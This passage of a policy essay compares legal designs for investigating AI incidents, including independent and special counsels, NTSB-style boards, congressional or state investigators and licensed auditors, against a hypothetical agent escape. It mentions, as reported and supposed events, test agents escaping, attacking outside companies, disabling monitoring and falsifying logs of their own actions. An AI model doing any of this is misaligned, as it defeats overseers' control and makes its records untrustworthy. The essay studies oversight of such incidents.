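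Those staff may refuse to testify if their answers could incriminate them. A prosecutor can overcome this by asking a court to grant them immunity, which bars prosecutors from using their testimony, or anything learned from it, against them. An engineer who had misconfigured a test could then describe the mistake without fear of helping to convict herself. But a counsel would have to choose carefully whom to immunise, because immunised testimony can ruin a later trial, as it did in the Iran-Contra cases.

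Prosecutors can also use the threat of charges to change how a company behaves. In many corporate cases, the Justice Department agrees not to pursue a charge if the company admits certain facts, pays a penalty and reforms its practices, sometimes under an outside monitor. A developer might accept stricter testing rules in such an agreement, though the admitted facts would usually cover only what prosecutors needed to support the charge.

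### Why people and companies stop explaining

A grand jury can start investigating on very slight suspicion, but prosecutors may not use it merely to collect facts for a safety report. A counsel who became convinced that nobody had committed a crime would have to stop using subpoenas, even if nobody yet knew why the agents had escaped.

In *Ohio v. Reiner* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the right to silence protects even a witness who claims to be innocent, if the answers might reasonably help a prosecutor. After an AI incident, a sensible lawyer would advise silence to whoever had set up the test, chosen the training rewards or read the security alerts. Giving one engineer immunity would not compel the next to testify, and a counsel would hesitate to immunise everyone before knowing who was responsible.

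A company under criminal investigation hires lawyers, who often take over its internal inquiry. Under *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the lawyers' interviews with employees are normally confidential. The prosecutor can still question those employees about the same facts, but may never see the company's best account of what went wrong.

Even when a counsel finds the cause, publishing it may be difficult. Federal rules forbid prosecutors and grand jurors to reveal what happened before the grand jury, with a few exceptions. These exceptions don't generally include sharing grand jury material with a safety agency, so a counsel who discovered a dangerous flaw might need a court's help to warn other developers. These rules do not usually cover records that agents seize under a warrant or that exist independently of the grand jury. A law for AI incidents should also let the counsel disclose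 urgent technical findings while the case is open, instead of leaving them for the final report.

### Which federal crimes could fit

The obvious charge after a break-in by AI agents is computer hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some offences under the act require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to attack targets inside a closed test, not Hugging Face. The agents' reasoning identified the attack as outside their tasks, but a prosecutor cannot charge software, and no court appears to have treated a model's reasoning as its developer's intent.

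A prosecutor would therefore look for a person who had learned what the agents were doing and let them continue. In OpenAI's case, much would depend on what people understood when they read the two early security alerts. An employee who knew that the agents were attacking an outside company and kept them running to see what would happen might well be guilty. So might one who deliberately avoided finding out. But the Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that recklessness and negligence do not amount to such wilful blindness. An employee who took the alerts for a normal part of a hacking test would probably have committed no crime.

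Charging the company instead would not solve the problem, because prosecutors would still have to prove that an employee committed a crime. Under federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine what several of a bank's employees knew. That approach might help prosecutors prove what OpenAI knew as a company, but they could not easily use it to prove that the company intended something none of its employees intended.

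A few federal crimes require only negligence, or even less. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts under a law against negligently causing deaths on ships. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem.

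No comparable federal offence covers careless testing of AI models. Even if a model's escape killed people, states would probably have to bring most homicide charges, because federal manslaughter law applies mainly in places such as military bases and ships at sea.

Congress could make it a crime to run a dangerous test without adequate isolation. That would give an independent counsel something to charge, but it would also make engineers more reluctant to admit ordinary mistakes. An offence limited to senior executives who knowingly ignored a specific safety duty would probably do less harm to the inquiry.

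### Lying about an incident afterwards

A prosecutor is in a much stronger position if someone covers up an incident. Knowingly lying to federal officials about something important carries up to five years in prison, and destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20. The prosecutor only has to show what a person knew and what that person then said or deleted, which prosecutors are used to doing. They do not have to explain why the agents escaped or prove that anyone wanted them to.

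In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach, but Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, hid the new one from the commission and arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 for a promise to keep quiet. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstruction and of concealing a felony.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. The Justice Department charged Boeing with deceiving the aviation regulator about that system, not with designing it badly. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, and the department dropped the charge in 2025 under a later settlement. A jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former Boeing pilot, so even a case about deception can be hard to win against a person.

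AI agents complicate these cases. Some of OpenAI's agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, so a false log might not mean that a person lied. The prosecutor would have to show that someone knew the log was false and passed it on anyway. A charge of concealing a felony might also fail, because it requires that somebody committed a felony. Human hackers committed one in Uber's case, but there may have been no felony at OpenAI.

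Reporting laws therefore matter to prosecutors as well as safety officials. The federal law on false statements covers matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, so it would not normally apply to a developer's report to California. If the FRONTIER bill became law, developers would report to the Commerce Department, and a knowingly false report would be a federal crime.

### How the NTSB investigates a crash

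The NTSB cannot charge anyone. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, it does not investigate crimes, and the police or the FBI take the lead if a crash turns out to be criminal. A prosecutor who arrived early could therefore push the safety investigators aside. A law that created both a prosecutor and a safety investigator for AI incidents would have to give each access to the evidence from the start.

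An airline's duties begin as soon as a reportable accident happens, even if nobody suspects a crime. It must preserve the wreckage as far as possible. It must also keep all related "records, reports, internal documents, and memoranda" until the board releases them, under a rule that FindLaw reprints in *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, anyone who knowingly hides part of the aircraft can face up to ten years in prison.

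The board then sends investigators to the scene. After a major accident, one of its five members goes with them and speaks to the press (NTSB, 2024). The investigators collect maintenance records and flight data and conduct interviews. The board can also hold a hearing, normally in public, to establish the facts.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only about 400 employees, so it relies on the companies involved for much of its technical knowledge. The NTSB's *The Party System* describes how the board makes an airline or manufacturer a "party" to the investigation. The company can send only technical experts, not lawyers, and the experts report to the board during the investigation. They check the factual reports for accuracy, and the board puts the reports in a public file.

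The parties then have to leave the investigation before the analysis, though they can propose their own findings and recommendations, which also go into the public file. The board's staff draft the report, and in major cases the members vote in public on the probable cause. The board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. It cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations, so its staff keep pressing the companies and regulators that received them to act.

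A company could still use its place in the investigation to influence the findings or prepare for lawsuits. The board's main remedy is to remove the company. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because Tesla had published information the board had not yet checked. Tesla said it had left by choice. The investigation continued because the board could still compel evidence. METR's team could not have compelled evidence if it had fallen out with OpenAI.

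The law also keeps the board's conclusions out of suits for damages, so a company has less reason to contest them. One federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. Injured people can still generally use the factual reports and hire their own experts to interpret them.

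Copying this rule for AI would protect developers less than they might hope, because it covers only a "civil action for damages". California's suit against OpenAI seeks other remedies, so the state could argue that the rule does not apply. The rule would not stop a criminal case either. Congress could extend it to suits by the government, but states would reasonably object to losing the best available evidence.

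### The President's power over the board

The NTSB's design depended partly on its members' job security. They serve five-year terms, and the statute lets the President dismiss them only for cause. On May 5, 2025, Alvin Brown, a Democrat on the board, received a short White House email dismissing him immediately without giving a reason. He sued a month later. His term was due to expire on December 31, 2026, according to Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), and it had almost run out by the time the case ended.

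In March 2026 the White House also fired Todd Inman, a Republican member who had overseen the early work on a midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people. It cited reports of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing meetings. Inman denied the allegations and called the firing a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). The board then listed only three members, with a fourth about to join, and had more than 1,000 open cases.

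Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's case on October 31, 2026. She held that NTSB members exercise executive power and that, after *Slaughter*, Congress cannot protect them from removal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. This is one district judge's ruling, but it weakens the argument that Congress can protect an agency's members from removal because the agency only investigates.

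An investigator who worked for Congress might still fare better. The NTSB belongs to the executive branch and does more than investigate. For example, it hears appeals from pilots whose licences the government has suspended, and it can settle civil penalties for breaking some of its rules.

Nothing suggests that either dismissal changed the findings of an investigation. Career staff still gather the evidence and write the drafts, and the public file lets outsiders check much of their work. But the board's members have the final vote, and a President who disliked a draft could replace them before they cast it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the board also needs a quorum to act, so a President could delay its work by leaving seats empty.

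### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 as a rough equivalent of the NTSB for cyberattacks. It had no subpoena power, and its members were government officials and security experts from private companies who served part-time.

At a Senate hearing in January 2024, the cybersecurity executive Tarah Wheeler complained that the Cyber Safety Review Board's first two reports were too simple. If the board had investigated a plane crash, she said, it might have concluded that the pilot flew into the ground and should not do so again. She wanted full-time investigators with subpoena power, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). But she opposed giving that power to the existing board, because companies could have used it against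 their competitors.

The board's next report, published that April, was much better. In 2023 hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors and a poor security culture at Microsoft. It also found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate public explanation of the theft uncorrected for months, and had updated it only after the board asked about it repeatedly.

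An investigator without subpoena power can therefore criticise a powerful company in public and get it to correct its story. But Microsoft cooperated, and it had a strong reason to, because the victims included some of its most important customers. A developer with less to lose might have refused. The board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know. A subpoena could not have changed that, although record-keeping rules in place before the breach might have helped.

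The board's weak legal position mattered more than its lack of subpoena power, because the Department of Homeland Security could dissolve it by memo in January 2025. The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees at the same time, so it does not seem to have targeted a particular inquiry. Since *Slaughter*, the President can probably replace the NTSB's members, but only Congress can abolish the agency.

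### The evidence an AI inquiry would need

Most of the evidence about an AI incident is on computers that the developer controls, and routine deletion could destroy some of it within weeks.

| Evidence | What it could establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, including versions saved during training | Whether the model would do the same thing again, and when the behaviour first appeared | Developer |
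| Logs of the agents' actions and reasoning | What the agents did and in what order | Developer; in part, cloud providers and victims |
| Test instructions, network settings and scoring software | How the agents got out and what they had to gain | Developer; sometimes a contractor |
| Training data and reward records | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Developer and its data suppliers |
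| Earlier test results and security alerts | What the developer could have known in advance | Developer; outside evaluators |
| Staff messages and records of decisions | Who let the test continue, and why | Developer; employees |
| Computing power | Whether a proposed explanation survives a rerun | Developer; cloud companies |

If agents can falsify their own records, the logs of a victim such as Hugging Face may be the only record of the attack that neither the agents nor the developer could have altered. An investigator should secure those logs first and compare the developer's account with them.

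The weights and the computing power would help an investigator most, because they would make experiments possible. If a team suspected that impossible tasks had led the agents to cheat, it could run the same model on solvable tasks and see whether the attacks stopped. It could also test saved versions from earlier in training to find out when the behaviour began. METR's team could not run either test on the main model behind the attack.

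Such experiments would be expensive and imperfect. Models do not behave identically every time, so the team would need many runs. Even then, a rare behaviour that appeared among tens of thousands of agents might not appear among a hundred. A model might also behave differently if it detected that the rerun was a test. The investigators would be recreating a dangerous situation, so they would need better isolation than the developer had used.

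A prosecutor could obtain nearly everything in the table by subpoena, but would need engineers' help to know what to ask for. Once the lawyers had enough evidence to decide on charges, a criminal case would seldom justify months of experiments. A safety investigator could spend months on them if Congress paid for the computing power and required developers to preserve the model weights.

### Protecting secrets without burying the findings

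Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some of this evidence secret, because a competitor or foreign government that obtained a model's weights could run the model. Investigators should therefore test the model on the developer's premises or in an equally secure facility, and avoid copying it. But the investigators, not the developer's staff, would have to control the experiments and keep the results.

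The NTSB already has a procedure for handling trade secrets. Under its rules, which CustomsMobile reprints, a company can ask it to withhold confidential commercial information. The board can still publish a trade secret if public safety requires it, after giving the company notice and a chance to object. An AI investigator could use the same procedure. A developer could object to publication but could not veto it, whereas OpenAI could veto publication by METR's team.

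A detailed account of how agents escaped could also be dangerous to publish, because it could help other people's agents escape from similar tests. Security researchers usually tell the affected companies first and publish the details once the companies have fixed the flaw. An investigator of AI incidents could do the same, with a fixed deadline so that a slow company could not delay publication indefinitely.

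Wheeler advised the Senate to keep classified information out of cyber investigations, because secrecy reduces public trust and few experts have security clearances. That would work for most incidents at private developers, but if the agents had escaped during a project for the Pentagon, the investigator would need some cleared staff and would have to publish a shorter report.

At the same hearing, John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council asked for broader protection that would keep everything companies gave the cyber board out of lawsuits and regulatory enforcement. Companies would probably cooperate more readily on those terms. But if the protection covered original documents, a developer could shield an embarrassing email by giving it to the safety investigator before anyone else asked for it. Congress could instead protect the investigator's conclusions and what employees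 said in interviews, and leave prosecutors and state attorneys general free to demand the original documents from the developer.

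## Other designs for an independent investigator, tested on one incident

Prosecutors and safety investigators look for different things, but both need someone to appoint them, pay them and keep others from stopping them. Congress and the states could arrange this in several ways, which are easiest to compare if every investigator has the same case.

### A hypothetical incident

In this hypothetical incident, a developer is testing agents for a new commercial model in 2028. The agents escape from the test, break into a freight company's computers and corrupt its shipping records. Deliveries stop for four days and the company loses $60 million, but nobody is hurt. The agents also disable some of the developer's monitoring, which probably makes this a critical safety incident under California's SB 53.

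The developer's engineers discover the damage within two days. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report it, but it takes five weeks. Perhaps its lawyers are still checking the facts, or its executives want to finish a round of fundraising first. The developer holds $3 billion in federal contracts, mostly with the Pentagon, and the President has praised it in public.

An investigator would need to find out how the agents escaped and why the report was late. Either answer could embarrass the federal government, which chose this developer as a major supplier, so it matters who can open and end the inquiry, what evidence the investigator can compel, who can bring charges and what the public will learn. The developer would also have good lawyers, so each design would have to survive a challenge in court.

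### A redrafted independent counsel

Congress could revive the 1978 law with the limits that many of its critics wanted in 1999. The new version could name developers directly and confine the counsel to one incident, its technical causes and any obstruction of the inquiry. The counsel would have two years and $20 million, and would have to publish a report on the causes after the first year.

The Attorney General would still decide whether to request a counsel, since *Morrison* relied partly on that power. An Attorney General who wanted to protect the developer could refuse, arguing that a late report to California is not a federal crime. The government contracts would make that refusal harder to defend. If the developer had falsely assured the Pentagon that its tests were secure, or had lied about the escape while negotiating a renewal, it might have committed federal fraud.

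Once in office, the counsel would have the same power to subpoena evidence and bring charges, and the same protection from removal, as under the 1978 law, so the deadline might be a bigger threat than dismissal. In the Whitewater investigation, Tucker's challenge to Starr's jurisdiction took 16 months, which would use up two-thirds of a two-year term. The law should therefore pause the deadline while a court considers whether the counsel has authority over the case.

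If the fixed budget ran short, the counsel would probably cut the experiments before the lawyers, because proving fraud does not require showing exactly why the agents escaped. Congress could prevent this by reserving part of the budget for technical work.

These limits would do little to protect the office in court. A single subject and a fixed term would help under *Morrison*, but the developer could still argue under *Edmond* that the counsel was a principal officer whom judges could not appoint. Critics in 1999 complained that counsels had too much time and money, but the present Supreme Court is more likely to object that the President has too little control over them.

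### A special counsel under the 1999 regulations

The Attorney General could appoint a special counsel without a new law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Powers of Special Counsel* (2001), the Attorney General must conclude that the matter deserves a criminal investigation, that the Justice Department has a conflict of interest or faces some other extraordinary circumstance, and that appointing an outside prosecutor is in the public interest. The special counsel must be a lawyer from outside the federal government.

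These rules suit an AI incident better than the 1978 law did in one respect. The Attorney General can appoint a special counsel to investigate a "matter" without naming a suspect, as Thornburgh and colleagues pointed out. The special counsel could therefore start with the agents' escape and decide later whether anyone had committed a crime.

The Attorney General defines the case in a factual statement, which does not have to be public. So in the hypothetical incident, an Attorney General could announce an inquiry into the attack on the freight company and privately leave the late report out of its scope.

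A special counsel has the powers of a US attorney, including grand jury subpoenas, and works without day-to-day supervision. But the Attorney General can demand an explanation for any step and block it as "so inappropriate or unwarranted" under the department's practices that it should not go ahead. The special counsel must also give advance notice of important steps. Thornburgh and colleagues noted that, under the department's manual in 1999, likely news coverage was enough to make a case sensitive, and prosecutors were supposed to give a week's notice where possible. An Attorney General close to the developer would probably hear about an indictment before the grand jury voted on it.

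The protection from removal is weaker than it looks, because good cause includes a violation of departmental policies. Thornburgh and colleagues observed that the more steps the Attorney General controls, the more grounds for dismissal there are. The Attorney General may not even need such grounds to end an investigation, since the special counsel must request a budget every year and the Attorney General then decides whether the investigation should continue. The regulations also create no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

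Congress would at least hear about a dismissal. The eCFR's *Notification and reports by the Attorney General* requires the Attorney General to explain any appointment or removal to the senior members of both parties on the two Judiciary Committees, and to tell them when the case ends about any step he or she blocked.

### The Mueller and Smith investigations

In May 2017 Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein appointed Robert Mueller, a former FBI director, to investigate Russian interference in the 2016 election. Rosenstein acted because Attorney General Jeff Sessions had recused himself. According to the Congressional Research Service, Rosenstein used the Justice Department's general statutory powers to make the appointment but applied the special counsel regulations to the investigation. He described the assignment broadly in a public order and gave the details in a secret memorandum.

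Mueller charged 34 people and three companies in less than two years. According to his report, Trump told the White House counsel, Donald McGahn, to have Mueller removed, and McGahn refused. Keeping Mueller in his job took both the regulations and an official who was willing to disobey the President, as some officials had been in 1973.

When Mueller finished in March 2019, he had to give his report only to the Attorney General, by then William Barr. Two days later Barr published a four-page summary of its main conclusions, which Mueller complained did not fully capture the substance of his work. Barr released the report itself in April, with some parts blacked out.

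One witness refused to obey Mueller's grand jury subpoenas, arguing that the Constitution required the President to appoint Mueller with the Senate's consent. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument, the Congressional Research Service explains, because an Attorney General had enough control over a special counsel to make the special counsel an inferior officer under *Edmond*.

Jack Smith fared much worse. Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed him in 2022, and he charged Trump in two cases, one over classified documents Trump had kept after leaving office. On July 15, 2024, Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed the documents case because she found Smith's appointment and funding unlawful, as Pompilio (2024) reported in *Judge Cannon Dismisses Trump Classified Documents Case*. She held that no statute gave Garland the power to appoint Smith, and that Smith could not draw on the permanent fund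 Congress had created in 1987 for independent counsels.

The ruling broke sharply with earlier ones. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Judge's Ruling on Special Counsel Veers From Recent Cases* (2024) described decades of legal tradition upholding the work of special prosecutors. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because Smith dropped the case against Trump after the 2024 election and the department later abandoned the case against Trump's two co-defendants. The ruling does not bind other judges, but any future target of a special counsel can try the same argument.

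Smith's report had two volumes, and the Justice Department published the one about the 2020 election in January 2025. According to Vance (2026), in *Finally. Volume II*, the volume on the classified documents is still secret, unlike virtually every other special counsel's report. Cannon permanently barred that volume's release in February 2026.

Nobody in the case opposed Cannon's order. Litman (2026), in *Putting Jack Smith's Report Back Under Wraps*, explains that the Justice Department agreed with the defendants and that Cannon had refused to let two groups seeking the report take part. An appeals court planned to hear the groups' challenge on November 2, but in October it took the case off its calendar without setting a new date. Litman is a fierce critic of Cannon, but these events are damaging even without his commentary.

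In the hypothetical case, a special counsel might find out exactly how the agents escaped and put it in a report that the Attorney General never released. Anyone appointing a special counsel for an AI incident should promise at the start to publish the technical findings, though a later Attorney General could break that promise.

The developer would probably rely on Cannon's ruling to challenge the appointment. Congress could remove that argument with a short statute, since Cannon accepted that lawmakers could authorise such an office, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Federal judge averts biggest legal threat to Trump by dismissing documents case*. *Slaughter* would be less of a problem for a special counsel than for an independent counsel, because the Attorney General controls a special counsel's work and can repeal the regulation governing removal.

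Hillman, a retired federal judge who once ran the Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, would abolish special counsels. In *Defenses Commensurate with the Danger of Attack*, he argues that the regulations governing them either violate the Constitution or mislead the public about who controls the prosecution. He would give sensitive cases to a new Integrity Division under a Senate-confirmed official with a long term like the FBI director's.

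A permanent division could keep its technical experts from one AI incident to the next, and Cannon's objection would not apply to its head. But the head's long term would not guarantee much independence. Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey in 2017, less than four years into a ten-year term.

### An investigator who works for Congress

The Supreme Court has allowed investigators who only gather information for Congress. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that Congress could not give executive power to the Comptroller General, an official whom Congress could remove.

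In 1985 Congress passed a law to reduce the federal deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, Congress's auditing agency, had to work out which spending cuts the law required, and the President then had to make them. The President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, but Congress can remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty.

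The Court struck down the arrangement seven to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that an official Congress can remove is under its control and so cannot carry out the laws. Working out the cuts was executive work because the Comptroller General had to interpret the law and the President had to obey the result.

An investigator for Congress therefore could not enforce the law, as *Buckley* had already implied. Congress should also avoid giving the investigator's findings automatic effects. For example, if a law cancelled a developer's Pentagon contracts whenever the investigator found that the developer had reported an incident late, the investigator's conclusion would bind the executive, as the Comptroller General's had.

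*Bowsher* is more encouraging about job security, because the Court took away the Comptroller General's power over spending cuts but left in place the rule allowing Congress to remove the official by joint resolution. Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that such a resolution needs the President's signature, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. If Congress gave an AI investigator the same protection, neither the President nor a narrow majority in Congress could dismiss the investigator alone. A hostile majority could still cut the office's budget.

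In the hypothetical case, the law could require the investigator to start work as soon as a developer reported an escape or a victim complained. The freight company could therefore start the inquiry by complaining during the five weeks when the developer was silent, and nobody in the executive branch would have to approve it. This is a big advantage over both kinds of prosecutor, who depend on the Attorney General to begin.

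The investigator could subpoena the developer's logs, test settings and staff messages. Employees could still refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A congressional committee can get a court order giving a witness immunity if two-thirds of its members agree, but after the Iran-Contra cases it should ask prosecutors first.

Evidence about the government's own role would be much harder to get. Presidents of both parties have resisted giving internal records to Congress and to officials who work for it. In 2002 GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for information about his meetings on energy policy, and a federal judge dismissed the case because GAO lacked standing. The investigator could subpoena the developer's copies of its correspondence with the Pentagon, unless they were classified. Those would show what the developer told the Pentagon, but not what officials said to one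 another about it.

The developer would probably argue that questions about the late report were really a form of law enforcement. The investigator could answer that Congress needs to know whether reporting deadlines work. That answer is persuasive if the investigator's report compares several incidents or recommends a change in the law.

The final report could be public, apart from trade secrets and classified material, and the Justice Department could not withhold it. If the emails showed fraud and federal prosecutors declined to act, the investigator could publish that too.

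### A state investigator

States have more freedom because the federal Constitution does not dictate how they divide power among their own officials. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902), and *Slaughter* is about the President, not governors. California could let judges appoint an AI investigator whom the governor could not dismiss, as long as the state constitution allowed it.

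State constitutions can also restrict who may prosecute. In 2021 Texas's highest criminal court held that the legislature could not let the state attorney general prosecute election crimes without a local prosecutor's consent. An office that is legal in one state might therefore be illegal in another.

New Jersey created an independent investigator, the State Commission of Investigation, in 1968. It can subpoena witnesses and publish its findings, but it cannot prosecute. The governor chooses two of the four members, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers choose one each. The commission originally investigated organised crime, but a state could use the same structure for AI incidents and add engineers.

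California's case against OpenAI suggests how much a state can find out. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena on September 30, 2026. According to his complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If these allegations are true, the state learned about roughly three times as many incidents as the public had.

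In the hypothetical case, the state could open an inquiry without federal permission. It could sue over the late report and bring criminal charges under its own laws, although proving that a person intended the break-in would be as hard as in federal court. The President could not pardon anyone the state convicted, because presidential pardons, including Bush's in the Iran-Contra affair, cover only federal crimes.

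The penalties might be too small to worry a developer with $3 billion in federal contracts. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation. In the OpenAI case, which uses an older law on unfair business practices, Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The total could be very small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. A court order requiring the developer to change how it tests its agents would probably matter more.

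Several states could share the cost of technical experts. Illinois passed an AI safety law in July 2026, after California and New York, and lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). The Illinois law requires confidential channels for developers' employees to report safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework. A joint team of engineers could serve all three attorneys general and would be harder for one governor to shut down.

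### Federal preemption

The main legal risk for a state is preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. If the FRONTIER bill passed, the hypothetical developer might no longer have to report to California, though the state could still sue it for deceiving the public. Arnold and Llerena want a federal safety investigator with priority over other agencies, and that priority could also delay a state's access to the evidence.

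The President cannot preempt state law on his own. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the task force still has to persuade judges that a law is invalid. It would have a harder time challenging an ordinary subpoena under a consumer protection law than a statute written for AI.

The developer's government contracts could give it further arguments. A contractor can often move a state case to federal court if the case concerns work it did under a federal officer's direction. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter crash, the Supreme Court also limited contractors' liability under state law for the design of military equipment. The limit applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about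 dangers it knew of.

Neither argument would help much in the hypothetical case, because the developer was testing a commercial model. If the agents had escaped from a project for the Pentagon, both arguments would be stronger, which would add to the state's difficulty in getting federal records.

### Private auditors under government licence

A government could instead license private companies to examine developers. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that *Slaughter* makes this option more attractive. Supporters of private auditors used to stress that these companies could pay more than the government and react faster. Wilf-Townsend adds that private auditors may now be the best remaining way to keep oversight somewhat independent of the White House, because Congress can no longer create a federal regulator whose leaders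 the President cannot dismiss.

He supports this by citing the administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026. After the company refused certain contract terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, but a federal court blocked the designation. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, which in practice forced it to withdraw them. According to Anthropic, the order contained no detailed explanation of the security concern.

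A President cannot fire the head of a private auditor by letter. Wilf-Townsend suggests giving auditors long licences, with a formal process for ending them, so that politicians would be involved only occasionally. Independent experts could also help the public judge whether a government claim about a dangerous model was true. He does not want complete independence, because he thinks elected officials should remain responsible for such an important industry.

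The argument is good but incomplete, because a developer can put pressure on an auditor too. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges this and cites an experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how serious the problem can be.

Gujarat had required the most polluting industrial plants to hire private auditors since 1996. The rules included strong safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. They often paid less for an audit than proper measurements would have cost, and some auditors had apparently not taken the measurements.

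Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
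- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. It averaged 45,000 rupees, compared with about 24,000 under the old system.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. The audits were less accurate for airborne particles. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of the plants were breaking the law on these, but standard audits caught only 7%.

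Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the choice of auditors. The plants cut their emissions by 28% in response, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

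Duflo and colleagues could not tell which of the four changes had the largest effect, because they introduced them all together. They also warned that the results might not apply to other industries, and AI differs in at least two important ways. The experiment involved dozens of audit firms, whereas only a few organisations can test the most capable models. A second auditor can check a pollution reading, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a test environment is secure.

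Even so, the experiment suggests a weakness in the Illinois law. From 2028, developers there must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), which gives them the same power over their auditors as the plants had in Gujarat. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a developer with weak standards could pass easily.

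In the hypothetical case, the auditor might already have approved the test that failed. It would then be investigating its own mistake as well as the developer's. A better law would have the licensing agency choose a different auditor after an incident, pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team repeat some of its tests.

The law would also have to give the auditor access to the developer's systems. A private company normally has no subpoena power, so if the developer refused, the auditor would have to ask the agency to enforce its request. The auditor could not charge anyone with a crime, and it could publish only what the law or the agency allowed. If the agency were federal, it could also end the inquiry by withdrawing the auditor's licence, although a required hearing would make this slower and more visible.

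The developer might argue that the government had handed its power to a private company. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection to a private company's role in a telecommunications subsidy, because the federal agency still made the final decisions. Private auditors of AI would probably be lawful if a federal agency did the same, but that agency would answer to the President, unlike a state licensing agency.

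### The designs compared

A federal investigator can have either the power to prosecute or a reasonably secure independence from the President, but probably not both. A state investigator could have both, except where the evidence belongs to the federal government.

| Design | Who can open and end the inquiry | What it gains | What it gives up | Likeliest legal challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrafted independent counsel | The Attorney General requests it and can remove the counsel only for cause; it ends after a fixed term | Full criminal powers and distance from the White House; a public report | A start without the Attorney General's consent; time and money for a very long case | Judges cannot appoint the counsel, and Congress cannot protect the counsel from removal |
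| Special counsel | The Attorney General opens it and can end it at a yearly review | Full criminal powers without a new law | Independence from the Attorney General; a guaranteed public report | No statute authorises the appointment |
| Investigator for Congress | A report or complaint opens it; Congress can cut the budget | A start without the President's consent; subpoenas; public findings | Charges, fines and binding orders; many executive branch records | The inquiry is really law enforcement |
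| State investigator | State officials | Subpoenas, lawsuits and charges beyond the President's reach | Most federal records; certainty that Congress will not override the state | Federal law preempts the state's |
| Private auditor | The licensing agency | Technical skill and speed; some distance from politicians | Subpoenas and charges; independence from the developer, if the developer chooses and pays the auditor | A private company is using government power |
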